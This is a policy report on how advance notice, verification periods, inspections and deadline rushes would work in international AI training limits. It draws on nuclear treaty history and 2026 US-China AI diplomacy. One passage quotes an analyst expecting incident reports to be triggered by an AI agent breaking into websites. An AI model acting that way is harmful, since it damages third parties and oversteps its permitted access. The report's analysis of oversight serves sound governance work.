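# Advance notice and verification periods in international AI agreements

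## What happens between announcing an AI commitment and applying it

An international limit on training or deploying AI models usually takes effect some time after governments announce it. During this advance notice period, governments can declare their chips, admit inspectors and test monitoring equipment, but laboratories can also finish work that the limit will soon forbid. Drafters therefore have to decide how much notice to give and what inspectors should have checked before it ends. They also have to word the dates and conditions so that outsiders can tell whether a party has met them.

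No binding international limit on training the most capable ("frontier") models is in force, so nobody has yet observed how states behave between announcing one and applying it. The evidence is indirect and comes from theory, arms control treaties, draft AI agreements and the calculations behind them, engineering studies of monitoring, and national laws and company pauses with set dates.

### One agreement from start to finish

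Suppose two states, A and B, announce today that from a later date any training run above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) will need approval from a joint commission. A training run is a computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine its output. Engineers measure the size of a run by counting its floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

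They count hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at 16-bit precision, so a newer chip that works twice as fast counts as two. State A owns 100,000 H100-equivalents. If this hardware runs at 40% of its rated speed, it performs 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

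The timetable below is invented, with round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Stage | When |
|---|---|
| Announcement | Day 0 |
| Signature | Day 60 |
| Entry into force | Day 150 |
| Baseline declaration | Day 180 |
| Baseline inspections | Days 180 to 330 |
| Application date | Day 365 |
| Notice of a training run | 30 days before each run above the threshold |
| Notice of withdrawal | 180 days before leaving |

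The announcement binds nobody, but it lets laboratories, chip buyers and investors plan for the limit. A laboratory that meant to start a large training run on day 400 now has a reason to start it on day 300, before the limit applies. Extra activity prompted by a coming limit is a deadline rush. The two governments may try to restrain it with a standstill, a promise not to exceed present levels while they prepare the full agreement.

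Signing the agreement on day 60 fixes its text. The ratifying bodies on both sides then debate the same wording, and officials can start hiring inspectors and designing declaration forms without worrying that the definition of a data centre will change.

Entry into force is the date on which the agreement becomes legally binding on its parties. The limit on training can start later. From day 150, A and B owe each other declarations and access to sites, but the limit applies only from day 365, the application date. The 215 days between are the verification period, when declarations, inspections and tests of monitoring take place. The two dates are separate because inspectors need a legal right to enter a data centre before the limit they will police takes effect.

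The baseline declaration is each party's first full statement of what it holds: every data centre above some minimum size, the number and type of chips in each, and any large runs already under way. All later checks are comparisons with this document, so an omission is damaging to the other side. If A leaves out one site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, that site would need about 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP at the same 40% of rated speed. A secret run there would be slow but possible, and inspectors who visited only declared sites would never see it.

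The baseline inspection is the first on-site check that the declaration is correct. Inspectors can count racks, read serial numbers and fit monitoring equipment, but they cannot show that there are no undeclared sites by visiting the declared ones. For that, B relies partly on national technical means, which are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals intelligence. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling plant that such a load requires, though the photographs cannot show what the chips are computing. The hidden site with 10,000 chips needs only about 7 megawatts, which makes it much harder to distinguish from ordinary industrial buildings.

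The parties must start obeying the limit on the application date, and by then each wants to know whether it would catch the other cheating in time. That depends on breach time, which is how long a party would need to exceed the limit once it decided to, and detection time, which is how long the other party would need to notice with the monitoring it has. Breach time for A's declared chips is 29 days. If B relies only on inspectors who visit every 60 days, A can start a forbidden run the day after a visit and finish it about a month before the next one. Much of the work in the verification period goes into bringing detection time below breach time.

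The text also has to address runs that start before the application date and cross the threshold after it. A run that A starts on day 350 passes 10^26 FLOP around day 379. Whether it needs approval depends on whether the rule applies when a run starts or when it crosses the threshold. If the rule applies at the start, laboratories have a strong incentive to begin runs on day 364.

After that, A gives notice 30 days before each run above the threshold, stating the run's size, location and planned dates. During those 30 days, the commission makes its decision and the inspectors set up their checks. If B suspects a run that A has not reported, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of the suspected site. A party that wants to withdraw gives 180 days' notice and stays bound by the limit until that period ends. If A withdraws, B can use the time to find out what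 went wrong and try to repair it, or to prepare for the limit to end.

### Notice of what?

"Six months' notice" can mean quite different things in this sequence, and discussions of AI agreements often run them together.

Notice of a rule is given once, and the notice period must be long enough for the slowest necessary preparation, which may be ratifying the agreement, recruiting inspectors or testing a monitoring device. Each added month also gives more time to laboratories that are rushing to complete training runs before the rule applies. Whether a longer period helps on balance depends on how the parties use it and whether a standstill holds in the meantime.

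Developers must keep giving notice of activities under the rule for as long as the agreement lasts, so any delay this causes also recurs. For a 29-day training run, 30 days' notice roughly doubles the time from decision to finished model, unless the developer files the notice while it is still preparing the data. Developers cannot use the notice period to act before the limit takes effect, because the limit already applies. The length of the period depends on how long a reviewer needs to read the file and arrange a check, and a regulator could plausibly shorten it with practice.

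Advance notice of withdrawal protects the parties who stay. In the example, B gets 180 days' warning of something A's chips could do in 29. But a party that prefers to cheat won't give notice, so a long notice period can't replace fast detection.

A period set for one of these settings therefore cannot be assumed to suit another. A treaty that requires six months' notice of withdrawal is not evidence that six months is enough to prepare for a limit on training, and a rule requiring states to report single events a day ahead is not evidence that inspectors could be ready in a day.

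### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have not yet announced one. They have a dialogue about AI and a plan for a channel to report incidents.

When President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed on a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The previous official talks took place in May 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named the planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important results, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade negotiations, took charge of the dialogue. They had held a first session by 28 September,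 China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

The main written commitments date from Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Each government published its own text. The seventh item in the Chinese list, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and records an agreement to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet contains nearly the same sentences but uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, instead of "AI".

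ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes slightly different dates for the next exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The Chinese commerce ministry's version was before the end of November. A meeting on 20 November would satisfy both Chinese versions but, on a strict reading, miss the American deadline by almost three weeks. The difference matters little for a conversation between officials, but similar ambiguity in an agreement that limited training could leave the parties arguing over whether a run was legal.

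Neither September text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what notifications each side would give the other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The fact sheet does not include that threshold.

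In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought some technical staff would have to work on it full time, and that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

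An incident report covers something that has already gone wrong, so even a well-run channel for such reports would give no advance notice of a rule, a training run or a withdrawal. It could still be useful groundwork for such notice. A government cannot notify others of a training run if its own laboratories have not told it about the run. The domestic reporting duty that Triolo puts first would help with both incident reports and notices of training runs.

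On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides in the dialogue to next share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would be a real step, since parties who cannot agree on how to test a model will struggle to agree on a rule that depends on the result. But Bessent's speech gave only the US side's expectations.

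Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, and Trump named super intelligence among the areas for more cooperation. The account doesn't mention a limit on training, a date for one, or any progress on the incident channel.

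Stronger claims about Shenzhen rest on news reports. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent is a senior official and had just returned from the meeting, so there is little reason to doubt that the subject came up. However, VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. In any case, the agreement concerns the use of AI in war, not the training of AI.

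BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also claims that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Nothing in the Chinese account matches this claim, which is best treated as unconfirmed.

The American position makes an early limit unlikely. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before the September summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi put more weight on human control in his remarks. After the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan). According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results might already be close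 to the most the relationship can bear.

Export controls can also take effect with little notice. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The restrictions took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an aggregator's account. If that is right, buyers had three days' notice, which left little time to stockpile. A government acting alone can move that fast partly because it does not need the other side to declare anything first.

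Agreements outside this channel do not fill the gap. The White House Accord is a voluntary undertaking by technology companies, and the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" is an appeal; neither binds a state. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) summarizes a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders as covering United Nations reform, nuclear risk, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, and does not mention AI in that summary.

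The same article gives an example of the risk in undated promises. In September the American and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In November they were still working on it, with slow progress amid differing views within the US administration. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

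## Theory: how the length of notice changes behaviour

Longer notice gives inspectors more time to prepare, but it also gives laboratories more time to rush. Two timing conditions specify what verification needs, and a simple rule from land economics predicts when a laboratory will rush.

### Two timing conditions

Let n be the length of advance notice and v the time needed to get verification working, both counted from the announcement. The readiness condition is:

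n ≥ v

The limit should not apply until inspectors can check it. Several preparations can go on at once, so v is the time taken by the longest chain of tasks that depend on each other, which is usually much less than the total for all tasks. In the invented timetable for states A and B, that chain runs from signature through ratification and declaration to the end of the baseline inspections on day 330. The limit applies 35 days later, from day 365, so if the inspectors fall two months behind, it will start before anyone can check it.

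Governments can shorten v by starting the technical work before they announce anything. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a precedent in *Proving the Negative* (2026). An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the verification system of the nuclear test ban treaty. Daley thinks an AI counterpart would need much shorter cycles of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises.

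After the application date a different inequality matters. Let d be detection time, r the time the other parties need to respond, and b breach time. The warning condition is:

d + r < b

A response is anything that stops the breach or cancels its benefit, such as a challenge inspection followed by a shutdown, or a halt to chip sales. If state B needs 10 days to respond, it has to notice a forbidden run on state A's declared chips within 19 days, not 29. B has to finish responding before training ends, because the operator can then copy the finished model to other sites. Daley writes that a regime that detects a run only after that point provides information rather than a warning.

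Breach time depends on where the limit lies and how much hardware a party has. One draft agreement would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Running at half their rated speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach that total in under six hours, a thousand in 23 days, and a hundred in about 231 days. Quarterly inspections might be adequate for a site with a hundred chips, but no schedule of visits would be frequent enough for a large data centre. There the parties would have to lengthen breach time, for example by disconnecting the chips from each other, or monitor continuously and agree in advance how to respond.

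AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside data-centre staff, question them and examine the hardware could make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide. That may well be right for runs that last weeks. To stop a six-hour run, the inspectors would also need to be on duty at the time and have the authority to switch the machines off.

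### How nuclear inspectors apply the warning condition

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has long planned its inspections around a similar comparison. Its equivalent of breach time is conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. IAEA (2022), the agency's safeguards glossary, estimates conversion times on the pessimistic assumptions that the state already has the plants it needs, has tested the processes, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon.

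The agency's timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should be able to detect the sudden diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium).

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
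| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals are close to the upper end of the conversion times, except for metal. According to the agency's glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. The warning condition is stricter, since it requires detection and response together to take less time than the breach. A state could finish converting plutonium metal in ten days, nearly three weeks before the one-month goal requires detection, so that goal is too slow even without counting the response. Conversion time excludes transporting the material and assembling the weapon, so the real margin is somewhat better than the table suggests.

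Specialists have disagreed for decades about how much the speed of detection matters. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported a broad range of opinion on how to define timeliness and how much of it inspectors need. Many member states cared more about assurance that nothing had gone missing than about deterring diversion through early detection. According to a book chapter from FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the IAEA in practice puts more weight on the quantity part of its inspection goal, which usually covers a whole year, than on the timeliness part. Nuclear practice is therefore a good precedent for matching inspections to breach time, but poor evidence that monthly or quarterly visits would be enough for AI.

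An AI agreement could also sort chips by how ready they are for use, as nuclear safeguards do with nuclear material. Chips in a working training cluster are like plutonium metal, because their operator could begin a forbidden run the same day. Chips in sealed storage are more like irradiated fuel. Someone would have to install, power and connect them first, so inspectors could visit less often.

The IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. This exception is harder to copy for AI, because a new inspectorate could hardly reach the same conclusion about chips in its first year. It would therefore have to start with the strictest schedule, when it had the least experience and probably the fewest staff.

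### Why a deadline can cause a rush

The nuclear powers hurried to test weapons before their 1958 moratorium, a well-known case of a deadline rush in arms control. Economists have studied the same behaviour in energy and land markets.

Climate economists call this argument the "green paradox", a name the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn gave it in 2008. Suppose an oil producer can sell a barrel for $70 today or $75 next year. At 5% interest, next year's $75 is worth about $71 today, so the producer waits. If the government then announces a $10 tax on each barrel from next year, waiting brings in only $65, worth about $62 today, so the producer sells now. If many producers do the same, a policy meant to reduce emissions increases them in the short run. The effect is weaker where wells and pipelines already run at capacity, and economists disagree about how large it is in practice.

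The rush should be more limited in computing than in oil, because a producer can leave oil in the ground and sell it next year, while unused chip-hours cannot be saved. A laboratory whose chips are already busy with training cannot use next year's chip-hours now. To train more now, it can move chips from other work, such as answering customers' queries, or buy new ones earlier than planned.

Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael, two American economists, worked out when a landowner will rush and tested the result on forests in North Carolina. Their rule, simplified from Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, is that a person acts early if:

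p × L > C

A person has reason to act early when pL is greater than C, where p is the probability that the restriction will take effect, L is what the person would lose under it, and C is the cost of acting early. Suppose a laboratory expects to earn $10 billion from a large model and $4 billion from the best permitted model, so L is $6 billion. Training early costs an extra $2 billion. If the laboratory thinks the limit has a 20% chance of taking effect, its expected loss is $1.2 billion, so it does not train early. If it thinks the chance is 50%, its expected loss is $3 billion, so it does.

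Credible inspection raises p, which strengthens compliance after the limit takes effect but also strengthens the rush before it. Lueck and Michael derive the same result for landowners, who have more reason to destroy habitat when the government is better at finding protected animals.

Longer notice changes a laboratory's behaviour mainly by making each response cheaper and allowing responses that were impossible before. With a month's warning, the laboratory can only divert chips it already has, and it may have to break contracts to do so. With six months, it can reschedule its projects and finish several large runs. Two years might be long enough to build a new data centre for the purpose.

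The landowners in the study were subject to rules protecting the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pines. American law let them cut their trees freely until the birds moved in. After that, under guidelines from 1985, they had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, which could cost them $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. An owner could legally avoid these restrictions by cutting the pines before they were old enough to attract woodpeckers.

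Lueck and Michael used US Forest Service surveys of 1,199 privately owned plots, conducted in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners harvested 385 of the plots between the two surveys. For each plot, Lueck and Michael counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles as a measure of how likely the birds were to arrive. They then estimated how the number of nearby colonies changed the chance of harvest, allowing for the age, value, species and productivity of the timber.

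The effect was moderate. For a 50-year-old stand, the predicted chance of harvest was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies, the average in the area where the birds were most common. Owners in such areas also cut trees about three years younger than those cut by owners with few colonies nearby. The estimated effect of colonies within 5 miles was in the same direction but not statistically significant, possibly because some of those plots were already restricted. Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed roughly 5,000 to 15,000 acres of habitat, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions.

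The study has clear weaknesses as an analogy for AI. Its landowners faced an uncertain risk with no date attached, whereas laboratories would face an announced deadline. The landowners were also numerous and hard to monitor, while a handful of companies do most frontier training. The early cutting also did not last. A later paper, Lueck and Michael (2004), found little evidence of it in data from the 1990s. The same paper found that species rules reduced harvests in national forests in the Pacific Northwest. Public managers do not keep the timber revenue, so they had less to gain from cutting early. A government that wanted to restrain its laboratories might likewise suppress a rush, but one that was itself racing would have a private owner's motives to hurry.

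Other land cases come closer to an announced rule. In spring 1999, after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimates that owners developed land about a year sooner because of a published map of protected habitat. In Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, owners felled thousands of trees in the six months after federal officials warned that a new woodpecker map was coming, according to an Associated Press article quoted in Reason's *Rare Woodpecker Sends Town Running for Chain Saws*. The town and wetland cases were striking enough to attract reporters, so they are weak evidence of how common or how large such rushes usually are. Together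 with the two statistical studies, they make it reasonable to expect some rush before an AI limit, but they can't be used to predict its size.

### What six months would allow

A simple calculation gives an upper bound on the computation a laboratory could do during the notice period. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, and 100,000 H100-equivalents at half their rated speed perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 15.8 million ≈ 8 × 10^26 FLOP

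This is about 800 times a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Each extra month of notice adds another 130 times the limit.

The figure assumes that the laboratory uses every chip for training, day and night, and buys no more. It also uses a 50% rate, compared with 40% in the earlier example. The calculation does not account for how the total is divided between training runs, although one huge run would produce very different models from hundreds of small ones.

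Much of this training would have happened without an agreement. Suppose the laboratory normally uses 40% of its capacity for training and raises that to 80% during the notice period. It then performs about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, half of which it would have performed anyway. A comparison between six months' notice and an immediate limit should count the full amount, while a comparison between an agreement and no agreement should count only the extra half.

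AI systems also become more capable during the notice period. A system's task horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If task horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, over a six-month notice period. A developer whose best system had a 10-hour horizon at the announcement would have one with a 28-hour horizon when the limit began. This estimate assumes that the trend continues and that performance on test tasks carries over to real work. The growth also includes gains from better methods, which a limit on computation would not stop.

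The 2.8 may matter more to negotiators than the 800, because they choose a threshold based on today's systems. By the application date, the systems in use would be considerably more capable, even if nobody rushed.

### Remedies and their costs

A standstill forbids the rush. To work, it has to take effect on the day it is announced, because announcing it in advance would cause another rush. But on that day the inspectors have no baseline declaration to compare anything with. Each side has to rely on national technical means to check compliance, so a dishonest party may carry on after an honest one has stopped.

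The effect of a standstill depends on its wording. If "present levels" means that no run may exceed 10^26 FLOP, the 100,000 chips in the example could still complete seven such runs in six months. A standstill also freezes the ranking of the parties, so the state in second place may reject it, and the state in first place may be tempted to prolong the negotiations.

Another option is to let laboratories continue but make them report large runs from the start, before the limit applies. This gives officials practice with the forms and shows each government how much training the other is doing. It needs a domestic reporting duty like the one for the incident channel, which takes time to create. The reports could also make things worse. If one government learns that the other side has doubled its training, it may do the same. Companies would also reveal their plans to a rival state while they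 were still free to compete with it.

The parties could also count the computation used during the notice period against what each may do afterwards. If a laboratory has put 8 × 10^26 FLOP into a model before the application date, any further training of that model would count from that total and need approval immediately. A stricter version would subtract a party's excess training from its later allowance. Both versions depend on reliable records kept from the first day, before inspectors have seen any of them, and a laboratory would have a strong motive to label training as something else. Companies that expect allowances to be based on past use will also raise their use early to get larger ones.

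An agreement can reduce L, the loss that a laboratory can avoid by rushing, by also covering models trained during the notice period. A laboratory has little reason to hurry if a model finished on day 300 faces the same restrictions on deployment and further training as one finished on day 400. This probably removes more of the incentive to rush than the other remedies, but investors will call it retroactive and may challenge it in court. Someone also has to establish when each model was trained. Laboratories could register a digital fingerprint of every existing model on the day of the announcement, and any large model without a registered fingerprint would count as new. Even then, researchers would keep what they had learned from a forbidden model, and no rule could recall a model that its developer had already published.

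The woodpecker case offers some evidence for reducing L. In 1992 the federal wildlife agency drafted a manual that halved the habitat it required for each colony, and in 1995 it introduced "Safe Harbor" agreements. According to News From The States, surveyors count the woodpeckers on a property when the owner joins, and the owner has to maintain only that number. If more birds arrive, the owner may remove their nesting trees after giving 60 days' written notice, so that officials can try to move the birds. Early cutting had largely disappeared from the data by the 1990s. That fits the theory, though other things may have changed between the decades.

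An AI version would guarantee that laboratories could keep every model that existed at the announcement, and it would cover every model trained later. Laboratories would then gain little by training more models after the announcement. However, the agreement would have to tolerate existing models, including any that its drafters already considered dangerous.

All these remedies work better with an early baseline declaration. In the invented timetable, A declares its chips on day 180, so it has half a year to move some of them to sites it does not intend to declare. The IAEA glossary describes a similar risk in nuclear diversion, where concealment may begin before anyone removes the material. Such transfers would be riskier if parties had to declare what they held on the day of the announcement and support the declaration with purchase records.

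### Access that reassures also exposes

The argument so far has assumed that states will let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) argue that this is usually where arms control fails. They say any deal must meet two requirements. Monitoring must make it likely enough that cheating will be caught (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state gains a large military advantage (the security requirement). Inspectors who confirm that a base has no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. If every level of access is either too little to reassure one side or too much for the other to accept, no deal is possible, even when both would be better off with one.

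Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. In each short period, secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability τ. Let S be the total benefit of the deal over a breakdown, and G the arming state's gain from success. Leaving out the small discount for future periods, Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal without inspections is:

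(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the benefit the arming state could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. With invented values of S = 20, G = 100, k = 1 and λ = 5%, the deal holds only if τ is at least 16%. If λ rises to 10%, so that cheating succeeds about twice as fast, τ has to reach 39%. This is another form of the warning condition, in which a shorter breach time requires better monitoring. If satellites and spies provide a τ of only 10%, the deal needs inspections to make up the difference, and those create the security problem.

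Coe and Vaynman illustrate the problem with three historical cases. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, France insisted on the inspections that broad arms limits would have required, but Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its military weaknesses. The powers did limit the building of large warships, which they could verify through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

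Two of the model's assumptions are optimistic for AI. In the model, everyone sees immediately when a state has successfully armed, but a state could keep a newly trained AI system secret for months. The model also has no false alarms, whereas a data centre's power use or network traffic could easily make a lawful project look suspicious. Both differences suggest that an AI agreement would need more monitoring than the model implies, and would therefore reveal more about the states it covers.

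Advance notice brings that exposure forward. During the verification period, each side reveals the location and size of its computing capacity while the other is still free to expand. A state could collect its rival's declaration and then leave before the application date. The parties can reduce this risk by exchanging information in stages, each releasing its next part only after receiving the other's previous one, but this lengthens v and therefore the notice period.

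The severity of the problem depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. States need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to verify a limit when the uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections are likely to reach facilities with unrelated secrets. Daley contrasts the paper's example of missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with its example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

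He places AI computing between the two. A large cluster is easy to see from outside, but it may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. An inspector checking that a run stayed below a threshold may want to see the workload itself, which could reveal how a leading laboratory organises its work.

Better monitoring tools do not necessarily solve this. Daley argues that the analysis that can find a forbidden run can also infer secrets from harmless-looking compliance data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments. A state that fears this will restrict the data it supplies. The other side then becomes less certain about compliance and demands more access, which increases the first state's fear. Daley proposes designing monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected state check what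 inspectors collected and kept. He says that whether this could work for frontier computing against a determined state is conjecture.

For the same reason, engineers cannot calculate a final value for d. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. An AI agreement would require similar judgements about the size of hidden run that inspectors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and with what probability.

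### When states would want to warn each other

Daley's own proposal is for the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size. An undeclared run of that size would be a violation. This is more modest than a limit, because neither country would have to stop training. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when it found a discrepancy.

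He argues that the bargain makes sense under three conditions. Both states must expect development to continue, neither can expect a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise must outweigh the benefit of secrecy. Each state then gives up some of its ability to surprise its rival and receives the same warning about its rival. Because nobody has to stop, laboratories also have less reason to rush before the duty begins, although one might still hurry to finish a project it wanted to keep secret.

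A state with a clear lead might refuse to give advance notice, and as Daley says, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. In the example of states A and B, a rival would learn of a large run 30 days before it started and about two months before it finished. The rival could use that time to move its own chips from other work, or to try to steal the model. If the leader expects only a brief commercial advantage from the new model, two months' warning does it little harm. If it believes the model would give it a decisive and lasting advantage, the warning threatens what it values most. The trailing state would welcome the arrangement for the same reason, and its enthusiasm might make the leader more suspicious.

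He also admits that training runs are an imperfect basis for notice. More efficient methods can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and some systems gain new abilities by using more computation to answer questions, which involves no new training run to declare. The parties would have to revise what they report as the technology changed.

States may also change their minds between signing an agreement and applying it. If one of two near equals pulls ahead in that time, it will have less reason to let the duty take effect. This is an argument for starting to exchange notices soon after signature, while both sides still expect to benefit, even if a limit on training has to wait until inspectors are ready.

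## Treaty history: from signature to the first inspections

Under some arms control treaties, inspections began years before the limits applied. Under another, the limit applied first and verification was left for later. One treaty led to a worldwide monitoring network, although its ban has never entered into force. The table gives the intervals in six treaties, based on their texts and on the dates when governments acted.

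| Treaty | Signature to entry into force | First declaration | First inspections | Limits apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 66 days | None | None | At entry into force |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | 16 years 5 months | Due at ratification; completed June 1988 | After entry into force, though a joint experiment took place in 1988 | 31 March 1976, 21 months after signature |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 176 days | At signature; update due within 30 days of entry into force | Days 30 to 90 after entry into force | Production and flight tests end at entry into force; all missiles gone within 3 years |
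| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 4 years 3 months | Within 30 days of entry into force | Second month after entry into force | Production and use end at entry into force; stockpiles gone within 10 years |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Not in force | None yet | None yet | At entry into force |
| New START, 2010 | 303 days | Within 45 days of entry into force | From day 60 after entry into force | 7 years after entry into force |

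Under the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START, inspectors reached their first sites within about ten weeks of entry into force. The time between signature and entry into force varied much more, from six months to over four years, because it depended on approval by legislatures. Drafters can specify how soon inspections must begin once a treaty is in force, but they can only guess how long it will take to enter into force.

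The 1963 treaty was the quickest to go from signature to entry into force. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and each government watched for violations with its own sensors, so nobody had to recruit inspectors. It was signed on 5 August and entered into force on 10 October, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

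### The test moratorium of 1958

Two rushes to test nuclear weapons took place in 1958. On 31 March the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. Only days earlier, it had finished its largest test series up to then, according to a history in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. President Dwight Eisenhower complained about the timing in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) and pointed out that Moscow had reserved the right to resume testing if the United States went ahead with a series it had already announced.

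Soviet and Western experts then met in Geneva and concluded in August that a control system could detect tests. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), he promised that American negotiators would be ready by 31 October. Premier Nikita Khrushchev accepted the date a week later, according to another document in the ICAAD archive.

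The American government had considered giving less notice. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Presidential Statement* (1958) set 1 October as the start of the suspension, as did the draft of 19 August, on which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles commented in *Telegram Secto 8* (1958). The final version extended the notice from 40 days to 70.

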